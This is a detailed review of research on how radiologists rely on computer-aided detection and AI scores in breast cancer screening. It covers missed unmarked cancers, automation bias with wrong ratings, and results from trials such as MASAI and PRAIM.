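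Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been invisible, so the researchers showed six senior readers where each cancer was and asked how hard it was to detect. The researchers then excluded six cancers that probably nobody could have seen. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% and readers without it recalled 54%. For cancers where the software had marked only other areas, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences remained statistically significant.

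Four of the six discarded cancers had no marks, so the comparison of 33% with 54% is based on five cancers. The 20 readers with CAD made 100 decisions about those five and chose recall about 33 times, 16 of them for a single cancer. A different five cancers could have given a noticeably different result.

Missing marks cannot explain all of the difference between the two groups. Readers without CAD had over three times the odds of recalling women with unmarked cancers, but they also had roughly twice the odds in every other row of the table, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly and women with no cancer. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers in the first group and 6 of the 19 in the second. The second group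 may simply have been more willing to recall, or CAD may make readers less willing to recall in general. Only the gap between the odds ratio for unmarked cancers, 3.2, and the ratio of about 2 elsewhere points specifically to the absence of marks, and that gap narrows when the six doubtful cancers are excluded and the 3.2 falls to 2.4.

The conditions of the experiment also made readers more likely to rely on the software. They knew the software from the trial, where it had missed a quarter of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, which the researchers deliberately did not tell them. Of the ten readers who later returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports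 that people depend less on CAD if they know about its drawbacks beforehand, so better-informed readers might have missed fewer of these cancers.

Half of the women in the set had cancer, a far higher share than in screening. The groups saw the same cases, so this can't explain the difference between them, but it makes the miss rates a poor guide to ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The specialists there missed a much higher share of the cancers than radiologists did when searching for the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

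Two other laboratory studies, both described in the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, support the conclusion that readers with CAD miss more of the unmarked cancers. Each study tested the same radiologists under every condition, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the results. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they detected more of the visible cancers that the software had marked and fewer of those it had not. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists mammograms without marks and with four sets of marks of varying quality. The radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate.

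### Missing the tumour or dismissing it

A reader could miss an unmarked cancer in two ways. The reader may search less thoroughly because the software has found nothing, and never notice the tumour. Or the reader may notice something doubtful but decide it is harmless because it has no mark. Both are omission errors, but they need different precautions. The ImageChecker's label included an instruction to investigate suspicious findings even when the software had not marked them, which can prevent only the second kind of error.

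The handbook chapter describes a variant of the second mechanism in which the reader follows the instructions exactly. A reader who would normally recall a woman because of a doubtful patch may wait to see whether the software marks it. The first decision is then "no recall", and it stands if the software leaves the patch unmarked. The reader never withdraws a finding, but CAD has still raised the amount of evidence needed for a recall. This could be one reason the readers with CAD in the 2004 experiment were less ready to recall women of every kind.

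To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers need to know what readers noticed as well as whom they recalled. Readers in the Taylor trial had drawn each abnormality on a form and scored how suspicious it was from one to five. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to these forms for the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert had identified 82 signs of cancer on the images, and the software had correctly marked 48 of them.

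With CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to draw signs that lacked a correct mark, and 3.7 points less likely to give them a score of three or more. For correctly marked signs, the two rates rose by 1.6 and 2.0 points. All four changes were statistically significant, and the average change across all signs was close to zero. Because the same readers read the same images in both conditions, this is better evidence than the 2004 experiment that missing marks affect readers, though it suggests a much smaller effect.

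With CAD, readers drew fewer of the signs the software had not marked, and the number they gave low scores fell slightly too. This would be expected if they had stopped searching early. If they had noticed just as many of these signs and only become less suspicious of them, they would have drawn the same number and given more of them low scores. But the form asked for features that suggested cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who saw a sign and dismissed it could have left it off.

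The forms also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls for these cancers were for the wrong place on the image, 196 with CAD and 196 without. A recall therefore doesn't prove that the reader saw the tumour, which may explain an odd result in the 2004 experiment. No reader with CAD recalled either of two unmarked cancers, but six readers without CAD recalled one and four recalled the other. Senior readers had judged both cancers almost impossible to detect, so these recalls were probably for something else.

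Direct observation favours the second mechanism. When researchers asked readers to think aloud while using CAD, some treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Another reader said she would probably have let a case go but would recall it because of the mark. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues wrote that early stopping was plausible but that they had found no evidence of it in the trial or in their own experiments. Thinking aloud is a poor way to detect early stopping, though, because readers can describe only what they noticed.

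Eye tracking could better show why a reader missed a cancer. If the reader's gaze never reaches the tumour, the search has failed, whereas a long look followed by "no recall" suggests that the reader considered it and dismissed it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that few researchers have measured how CAD displays change the way readers search. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a 2020 eye-tracking study by Drew, Guthrie and Reback, which used rare targets, as evidence that people miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them than when they have no CAD.

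Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has studied the same problem with people who have no medical training. They search for simulated cancers in real mammograms, which allows far more trials than radiologists have time for. One idea from this research is that a bright mark on an image draws attention even when people try to ignore it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the marks. This suggests that marks shown from the start make people stop searching sooner, although the experiment did not track what people looked at.

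If marks make readers miss unmarked cancers only by drawing the eye, removing the marks from the image should solve the problem. Patterson and Kunar tested this by replacing them with a text message beside the mammogram. In four experiments, 152 people taking part for course credit each judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The message correctly flagged 20 of these cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images. In two experiments, only flagged images had a message. In the other two, every image had one, either positive or negative. The wording also varied, from "Cancer Present" to the less certain "Cancer Likely".

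Overall, people missed significantly more cancers when the system had not flagged them. The gap was larger when every image had a message, so an explicit all-clear seems more persuasive than no message. The gap was also larger with the more definite wording. But in one experiment, where "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspect images, people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal.

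The researchers called the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers over-reliance, but their experiments had no condition without CAD. The same gap would appear if the messages helped people find the flagged cancers and had no effect on the others. The study shows that advice can influence decisions without any mark on the image, but not that people missed more unflagged cancers than they would have missed without CAD.

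Patterson and Kunar also separated two measures from signal detection theory: how well people could tell cancers from normal images, and how much evidence they needed before reporting a cancer. Averaged over the four experiments, people's ability to tell cancers from normal images did not differ significantly between flagged and unflagged images, but they needed much more evidence to report a cancer when the system had not flagged it. This suggests that people dismissed unflagged cancers rather than searched poorly. However, stopping the search early could produce much the same result, because someone who examines less of an image finds fewer cancers and also fewer harmless patches to mistake for one.

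Both mechanisms probably occur. Researchers have observed readers dismissing findings because the software had not marked them, but the evidence for early stopping in mammography is indirect.

### How an average of zero can hide gains and losses

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) examined whether CAD's effect in the Taylor trial depended on the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty, both of which varied widely. They measured each reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, using the readings without CAD. A reader who recalled every woman with cancer and no others would score 1, and a reader who recalled women at random would score about 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The difficulty of a cancer was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Every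 reader recalled 18 of the 60 cancers without CAD, so those cancers had a difficulty of zero.

The team then fitted two statistical models to the data, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. Subtracting one estimate from the other gave the effect of CAD for that combination. The map of these effects suggested two dividing lines, which the researchers used to check the pattern in the raw data:

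- The 44 less discriminating readers found slightly more of the 45 easier cancers with CAD. Their sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.8.
- The 6 most discriminating readers found fewer of the 15 harder cancers with CAD. Their sensitivity fell by 14.5 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 25.7.

Opposing effects of CAD can cancel out. Suppose, for example, that a study has 1,000 readings of cancers, and that CAD helps ordinary readers a little with easier cancers, hinders the best readers much more with harder ones, and changes nothing else.

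| Readings | Number | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers, easier cancers | 800 | 720 | 736 |
| Best readers, harder cancers | 100 | 40 | 24 |
| All other readings | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 790 | 790 |

Sensitivity is 79% with and without CAD, although CAD changed the outcome of at least 32 readings. The lack of a net change also depends on the mix of readers and cancers. With 600 readings in the first row and 300 in the second, the same effects would add 12 detections and remove 48, and sensitivity would fall by 3.6 points.

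The real trial is less evenly balanced than this. A gain of 1.6 points over the 1,977 readings in the first group is about 32 more cancers found. The best readers' loss of 14.5 points is about 13 fewer cancers found, because the second group had only 89 readings, and it reflects about 13 decisions by six people.

That loss also needs caution because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, and the confidence intervals do not allow for this choice. Some of the six readers picked out as the best were also probably lucky in the readings without CAD and would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this an unlikely explanation because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity (P = 0.08), but this is not very reassuring, since sensitivity is part of the ability score. The original trial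 had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

The 2008 reanalysis of the readers' forms offers some independent support. Alberdi and colleagues ranked readers by their performance across both conditions, which largely avoids the problem of lucky scores. CAD again helped the less effective readers and seemed to hinder the most effective 10% to 20%. But this analysis covered signs of cancer that the software had marked correctly, so missing marks cannot explain why skilled readers did worse. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the marks might distract them.

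The 2013 analysis does not settle the cause either. The software did not mark 11 of the 15 harder cancers, so skilled readers may have missed those cancers because they were unmarked. But when Povyakalo and colleagues repeated the check on only the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, the effect was not statistically significant. Their results make it plausible that CAD helps some readers and hinders others, but are much weaker evidence that the best readers are the most likely to rely on the absence of marks.

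### Whether it is reasonable to rely on the absence of marks

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may be right to give weight to the absence of marks, because it is some evidence against cancer. They also doubt that instructions could stop readers from using this evidence, since readers may not notice they are doing so.

The trial supports this argument for whole cases. The software left between three and six of the 60 cancers without any marks, compared with 21 of the 120 normal cases. If these rates held in screening, with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, an unmarked case would have a chance of cancer between about 1 in 350 and 1 in 700, compared with 1 in 200 before the software ran. In the 2004 experiment, a third of the unmarked cases had cancer, so a habit that does little harm in a clinic was bound to look very harmful there.

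A missing mark is less reassuring when a reader is unsure about a particular patch, because the software and the readers tend to miss the same cancers. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that Povyakalo and colleagues classed as easier, but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Suppose it also leaves unmarked 80% (an invented figure) of the harmless patches that worry readers. For a patch like the easier cancers, the absence of a mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by (8/45) / 0.80, or about 0.2, which is strongly reassuring. For a patch like the harder cancers, it multiplies them by (11/15) / 0.80, or about 0.9, which is barely reassuring. A reader who is unsure about a faint sign is probably looking at a patch more like the harder cancers, so the software's good average record makes the missing mark seem more reassuring than it is.

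Whether the habit is worthwhile also depends on what readers gain from it. In the trial, CAD reduced the recall of healthy women with no marks from 15.5% to 9.7%, the only statistically significant change for any of the four groups of cases. At the trial's rates, about 10 fewer healthy women would be recalled for every 1,000 screened. If the software misses a quarter of cancers and readers miss 2.3 percentage points more of those, as in the trial, they miss one extra cancer for about every 350 recalls avoided. If they miss 15 points more, the average for the visible cancers that the software missed in the 2004 experiment, they miss one extra cancer for about every 54 recalls avoided. The real ratio would be less favourable than either figure, because readers in the trial recalled far more healthy women than British readers do in ordinary screening and so had more false alarms to avoid.

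Readers would find it hard to learn from experience how much to rely on the software. Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter that people are most likely to notice the software's failures on cases where they are already reliable themselves. Readers who spot an unmarked tumour learn at once that the software can miss one like it, but if they overlook the tumour, they see another normal-looking image with no mark, which seems to confirm that the software was right.

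## What readers do with false marks and wrong ratings

Readers get much better feedback on a false mark than on a missing mark. They look at the marked patch, see ordinary tissue and conclude at once that the software was wrong. They reject nearly all false marks, but even experienced radiologists often follow the software when it suggests a wrong diagnosis.

A mark only shows the reader where to look, whereas a rating gives an assessment, for example that a mammogram is probably benign, so the reader begins with an answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of diagnostic AI, suggests that this matters because a clinician can check a flagged spot with little effort by inspecting it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, and the studies of marks and ratings differ in too many other ways to test it directly.

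### Why readers reject most false marks

Only about 1 in 230 CAD marks falls on a cancer, so readers are almost always right to reject marks, and they get constant practice rejecting them.

Experience seems to help readers resist false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that outlines possible aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Ten of the scans had false marks. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal 63% of the time without the software, but only 23% of the time with it. The three most experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases. The groups were tiny. The least experienced readers also gained the most from the software, which raised their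 sensitivity from 69% to 100%.

Readers who reject almost every false mark can still recall many more women. If they act on only 1.5% of the roughly 2,000 marks per 1,000 women, and each of those marks is on a different woman they would not otherwise have recalled, they recall 30 more women per 1,000. Fenton and colleagues measured about the same increase in American clinics in 2007.

Some readers may act on a mark without believing it is correct. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences.

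### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested CAD on cancers that readers had already missed, using 120 mammograms that the Florence screening programme had reported as negative. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer within two years, and 89 did not. Reviewers who did not know the outcome could clearly see 11 of the 31 cancers on the old images, while the other 20 showed only minimal signs. Nineteen radiologists read the whole set without CAD, then again a week or two later with the CAD marks on a paper printout. The software had marked 82% of the cancer-free cases.

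The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. Their recall rate for cancer-free cases also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. Both increases were statistically significant, and sensitivity rose for 17 of the 19 radiologists.

The radiologists may have judged the images better or simply recalled more women. Fenton and colleagues used the ROC area to separate the two, but d′, a measure from signal detection theory, needs only the recall rates for women with and without cancer. It assumes that readers' suspicion follows one bell curve for women without cancer and another of the same width, further up the scale, for women with cancer. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′, and it stays the same if readers only move their threshold for recall. To calculate it, convert each recall rate to a position on the standard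 bell curve and subtract the position for healthy women from the position for women with cancer:

- without CAD, −0.460 − (−0.955) = 0.495
- with CAD, −0.199 − (−0.708) = 0.509

If the radiologists had worked without CAD but been willing to recall 23.9% of the healthy women, they should have found about 41.6% of the cancers, nearly the same as the 42.1% they found with it. The marks may have helped a little with the 11 clearly visible cancers, 10 of which the software had marked. The radiologists found 62.6% of those, compared with the 60% expected from a lower threshold alone. The calculation is only approximate because it pools 19 people with different thresholds, but it suggests that nearly all of the gain came from recalling more women.

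The scoring rule contributed to this. Ciatto and colleagues kept every recall from the first session and used the second only to add more, as CAD is meant to be used. But the radiologists dropped many of their earlier suspicions. For the 16 cancers that the software had not marked, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and in only 31 with it. If the researchers had counted those lost detections, sensitivity with CAD would have been at most 34%, barely better than without it.

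Ciatto and colleagues considered the extra recalls acceptable, but they estimated that CAD would raise the sensitivity of a whole screening programme by only 0.9 percentage points. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is one more cancer detected for every 22,000 women screened. A seven-point rise in recalls would mean about 1,500 extra recalls among those women. The rise would probably be smaller in ordinary screening, where readers recall far fewer healthy women than they do in a test.

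### Wrong ratings in a simulated system

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean there is nothing suspicious, 3 means probably benign, 4 means suspicious, and 5 means cancer is very likely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while a computer displayed a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

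The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the experience figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
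|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the wrong suggestions were too high, making the mammogram seem more suspicious than it was. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow these. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one.

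A radiologist can choose the wrong category without making the wrong decision about the patient. Choosing 5 instead of 4 is an error on this measure, but the woman would normally have a biopsy either way. The figures from Dratsch and colleagues therefore cannot be read as rates of missed cancers or unnecessary recalls. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, treated 1 and 2 as the same answer, and did the same for 4 and 5.

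These figures also do not measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The right and wrong suggestions were on different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult, and the right ones probably raised accuracy above what the radiologists could have managed alone. Suppose the very experienced group would have rated 70% of both sets correctly without help. Right suggestions would then have raised its accuracy by 12 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 25, less than the 37-point gap in the table.

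The comparison between levels of experience is more secure, because every group saw the same mammograms and suggestions. The groups did equally well when the suggestion was right, as expected if anyone can copy a correct answer. They differed only when the suggestion was wrong and they had to work out the answer themselves. The inexperienced group, after five months of reading mammograms, may often have been unable to do so. According to Diagnostic Imaging, these radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. The result for the very experienced group is based on only 60 readings by five people.

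Radiologists might follow wrong ratings more or less often in a clinic than they did in the study. Ten correct suggestions in a row encouraged trust, and no mistake could harm a patient. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez considers typical of systems in clinical use. That gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious, and they might check less if errors were rarer.

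Some of the same researchers ran a larger experiment that also used invented suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated each breast separately on 15 mammograms. Of the 30 suggestions, 4 were too high and 4 too low, mostly by one category. The radiologists were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. They rated the breast too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when the suggestion was too high.

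The researchers also tried to make the radiologists more critical. Some could open a heatmap, which coloured the areas that had supposedly led to the rating, and some could also see a chart of the contributing factors. Others watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. None of this significantly changed their errors. The charts could hardly have helped, because the radiologists looked at them for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

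However, anyone who copied every suggestion would have beaten the average radiologist, because the suggestions were right 73% of the time and the radiologists only 64%. When the radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. They followed too many wrong suggestions and also rejected too many right ones, and telling them to be more sceptical would have helped only with the first problem.

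### Tests with commercial software

Experiments with real products confirm that ratings influence radiologists, but the effect is not always harmful. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested a commercial system that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 and marks suspicious places. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again with the AI at least six weeks later. Two of them judged each mammogram separately and discussed any that either had flagged.

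With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. This is the opposite of what happened in Florence, probably because the newer software rated few healthy women as suspicious. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, and the radiologists' figures moved towards both. The radiologists also got better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, with d′ rising from about 1.33 to 1.75.

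In their separate readings, the radiologists changed 168 decisions from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, but the other 57 involved women with cancer. Without the AI, the radiologists had flagged a third of the healthy women, far more than in ordinary screening, so they had unusually many false alarms to correct. In a clinic, where most women are healthy and readers flag few of them, the balance of gains and losses could be very different.

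AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment published in 2026 by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, with ten readers and 60 mammograms. A commercial system had made false marks on 14 of the cancer-free cases. Readers correctly decided not to recall 21% of these women without the AI and 39% with it, so the false marks did not increase recalls. This may be because each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score can reassure readers even though the mark draws attention to the spot. On one normal mammogram, the software gave its three marks scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six readers would have recalled the woman without the AI, but only two did with it.

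The same reassurance may be dangerous when the software misses a cancer. For 14 such cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, much as readers using the older systems missed more unmarked cancers. The test contained far more software errors than ordinary work would, and readers always used the AI in their second reading, so these figures are also poor estimates of what happens in a clinic.

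When software gives both marks and ratings, a changed decision does not show which one influenced the reader. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had changed a category after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Trust was the main reason when they became more confident without changing the category.

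### Why a nomination is closer to a rating

Reviewers of military nominations usually receive a rating as well as a location, because the algorithm proposes that the object, place or person there is a possible target. A reviewer can look at the location quickly, but checking the proposed classification means working through the evidence again. Experienced radiologists' success at dismissing false marks from older CAD systems is therefore a weak reason to expect reviewers to dismiss false nominations. The closest comparison in mammography is with suggested categories that were too high. Experienced radiologists resisted these better than beginners did, but not reliably.

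## What newer software and other ways of sharing the work changed

Deep-learning software has done better in ordinary screening than the older systems did. In three large studies from Sweden and Germany, radiologists working with it found at least as many cancers as two radiologists working without it. These studies measured the combined performance of radiologists and software, so a good result doesn't show that the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

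### Fewer marks and a score for the whole examination

Transpara, a deep-learning product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, learned from labelled examples. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including more than 10,000 annotated cancers. Some of the annotations were on earlier mammograms in which radiologists had overlooked a visible tumour, so the software could also learn from cancers that people miss.

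Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of examinations should receive each score. It also marks suspicious places, but Lång and colleagues set it to show marks only on examinations with a score of 8 or more. About 70% of all examinations therefore had no marks, compared with 36% of the normal cases that Gilbert and colleagues tested with the ImageChecker.

The score separates women by risk far better than the older marks did. The table shows the cancers that radiologists found among the first 40,000 women screened with Transpara in MASAI, a Swedish trial. It leaves out the 306 women whose images the software failed to score.

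| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In the earlier worked example for the older software, 1 in 160 marked cases and 1 in 540 unmarked cases had cancer. The table counts only cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it makes a low score look safer than it is.

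One software update improved performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on those they missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past mammograms from Norway. The older version, which MASAI also used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%.

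### Four ways of dividing the work

Screening programmes and researchers have used the newer software in four roles:

- As an independent reader, the software judges a mammogram separately from a radiologist, who does not see its result. If either flags the case, radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman.
- As a sorter, the software scores the mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists do so.
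- As a safety net, the software shows nothing until a radiologist has judged the mammogram normal. If the software's score is very high, an alert then points to the suspicious place, and the radiologist either keeps or changes the decision.
- As an aid during reading, the software displays its score and marks while the radiologist is still deciding.

Software used as an aid can influence a radiologist's whole search, but it can't sway a radiologist who never sees its output. Many programmes combine these roles. MASAI used the software both to sort examinations and as an aid. The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) tested a safety net together with a label that showed radiologists which examinations the software had classified as normal.

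### Software as an independent reader

ScreenTrustCAD, led by Karin Dembrower of Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, tested AI software as an independent reader of mammograms from 55,581 women. Two radiologists also read every mammogram, without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a case went to a consensus discussion if its AI score exceeded a preset level, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers did not randomise the women. Each woman had all three readings, so she served as her own comparison, as most women did in CADET II.

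According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The main outcome was cancer detected within three months of the mammogram (Physician's Weekly, 2023), so it excluded interval cancers that appeared later.

Independent reading removes one cause of omission errors, because radiologists who can't see the software's marks can't be reassured by the absence of one. Target review would have this protection only if a second analyst examined the evidence without knowing what the algorithm had nominated. In ScreenTrustCAD, the protection ended at the consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's findings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged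 them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate, or the radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on them.

### Software that decides how many people read a case

The MASAI trial provides the strongest evidence because it randomised women and counted the cancers that screening missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with the AI software Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to switch on Transpara's marks only after reading the images. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read, so they could not favour one group.

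In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. That is 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765) and needed 44% fewer readings.

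*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did meet its main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

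Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening, and the fall in interval cancers accounts for about 2.4 of the 6.7 percentage points. If radiologists in the AI group had found only 262 cancers at screening and still had 82 interval cancers, their sensitivity would have been 76.2% (262 of 344), which is 2.4 points higher than without AI.

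By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number at the start. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found 23 more in situ cancers in the AI group, 21 of them DCIS, but no more lowest-grade DCIS.

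MASAI tested the marks, the scores and the change in the number of readers together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the trial covered only one AI product, one make of mammography equipment and one round of screening. Most of the radiologists were also experienced.

The radiologists did not always follow the software. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false positives as a sign that the software had not caused harmful automation bias. But false positives can reveal only commission errors, since a radiologist who passes over a cancer because of its low score doesn't add a false positive.

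Radiologists may also come to rely on the software more over time. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women across both groups, which was not quite statistically significant, and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and may have trusted it more as they saw the results for recalled women. Those results exclude cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

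### An alert after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM included 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used the AI viewer. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal and was set to trigger the safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net was triggered for 3,959. An alert appeared for the 2,233 of them whose mammograms a radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. At least 1 in 11 alerts therefore pointed to a woman with cancer, compared with about 1 in 230 of the older CAD marks, so radiologists who habitually rejected nearly all the alerts would dismiss many correct ones.

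Eisemann and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, because a second radiologist also read these mammograms and might have flagged some of them. Radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they knew an alert could follow. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it for examinations the AI had tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. This put more of the likely cancers in the control group. The unadjusted cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. After adjustment for the AI's tag and the radiologists who read the mammogram, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

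The adjustment made an even bigger difference to recalls. Before it, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, but the adjusted figures were 37.4 and 38.3. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary treatment that should have had no effect, and estimated an effect close to zero. This supports the adjustment but can't replace randomisation. The study also counted only cancers found at screening, because counting interval cancers would take another two to three years.

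### How sorting changes what readers expect

When software sorts mammograms by risk, it also changes how often readers see cancer. An experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which half the women had cancer, suggests how this might affect their decisions. Radiologists had already read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where they found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, radiologists reading without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. Nobody had told them how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women.

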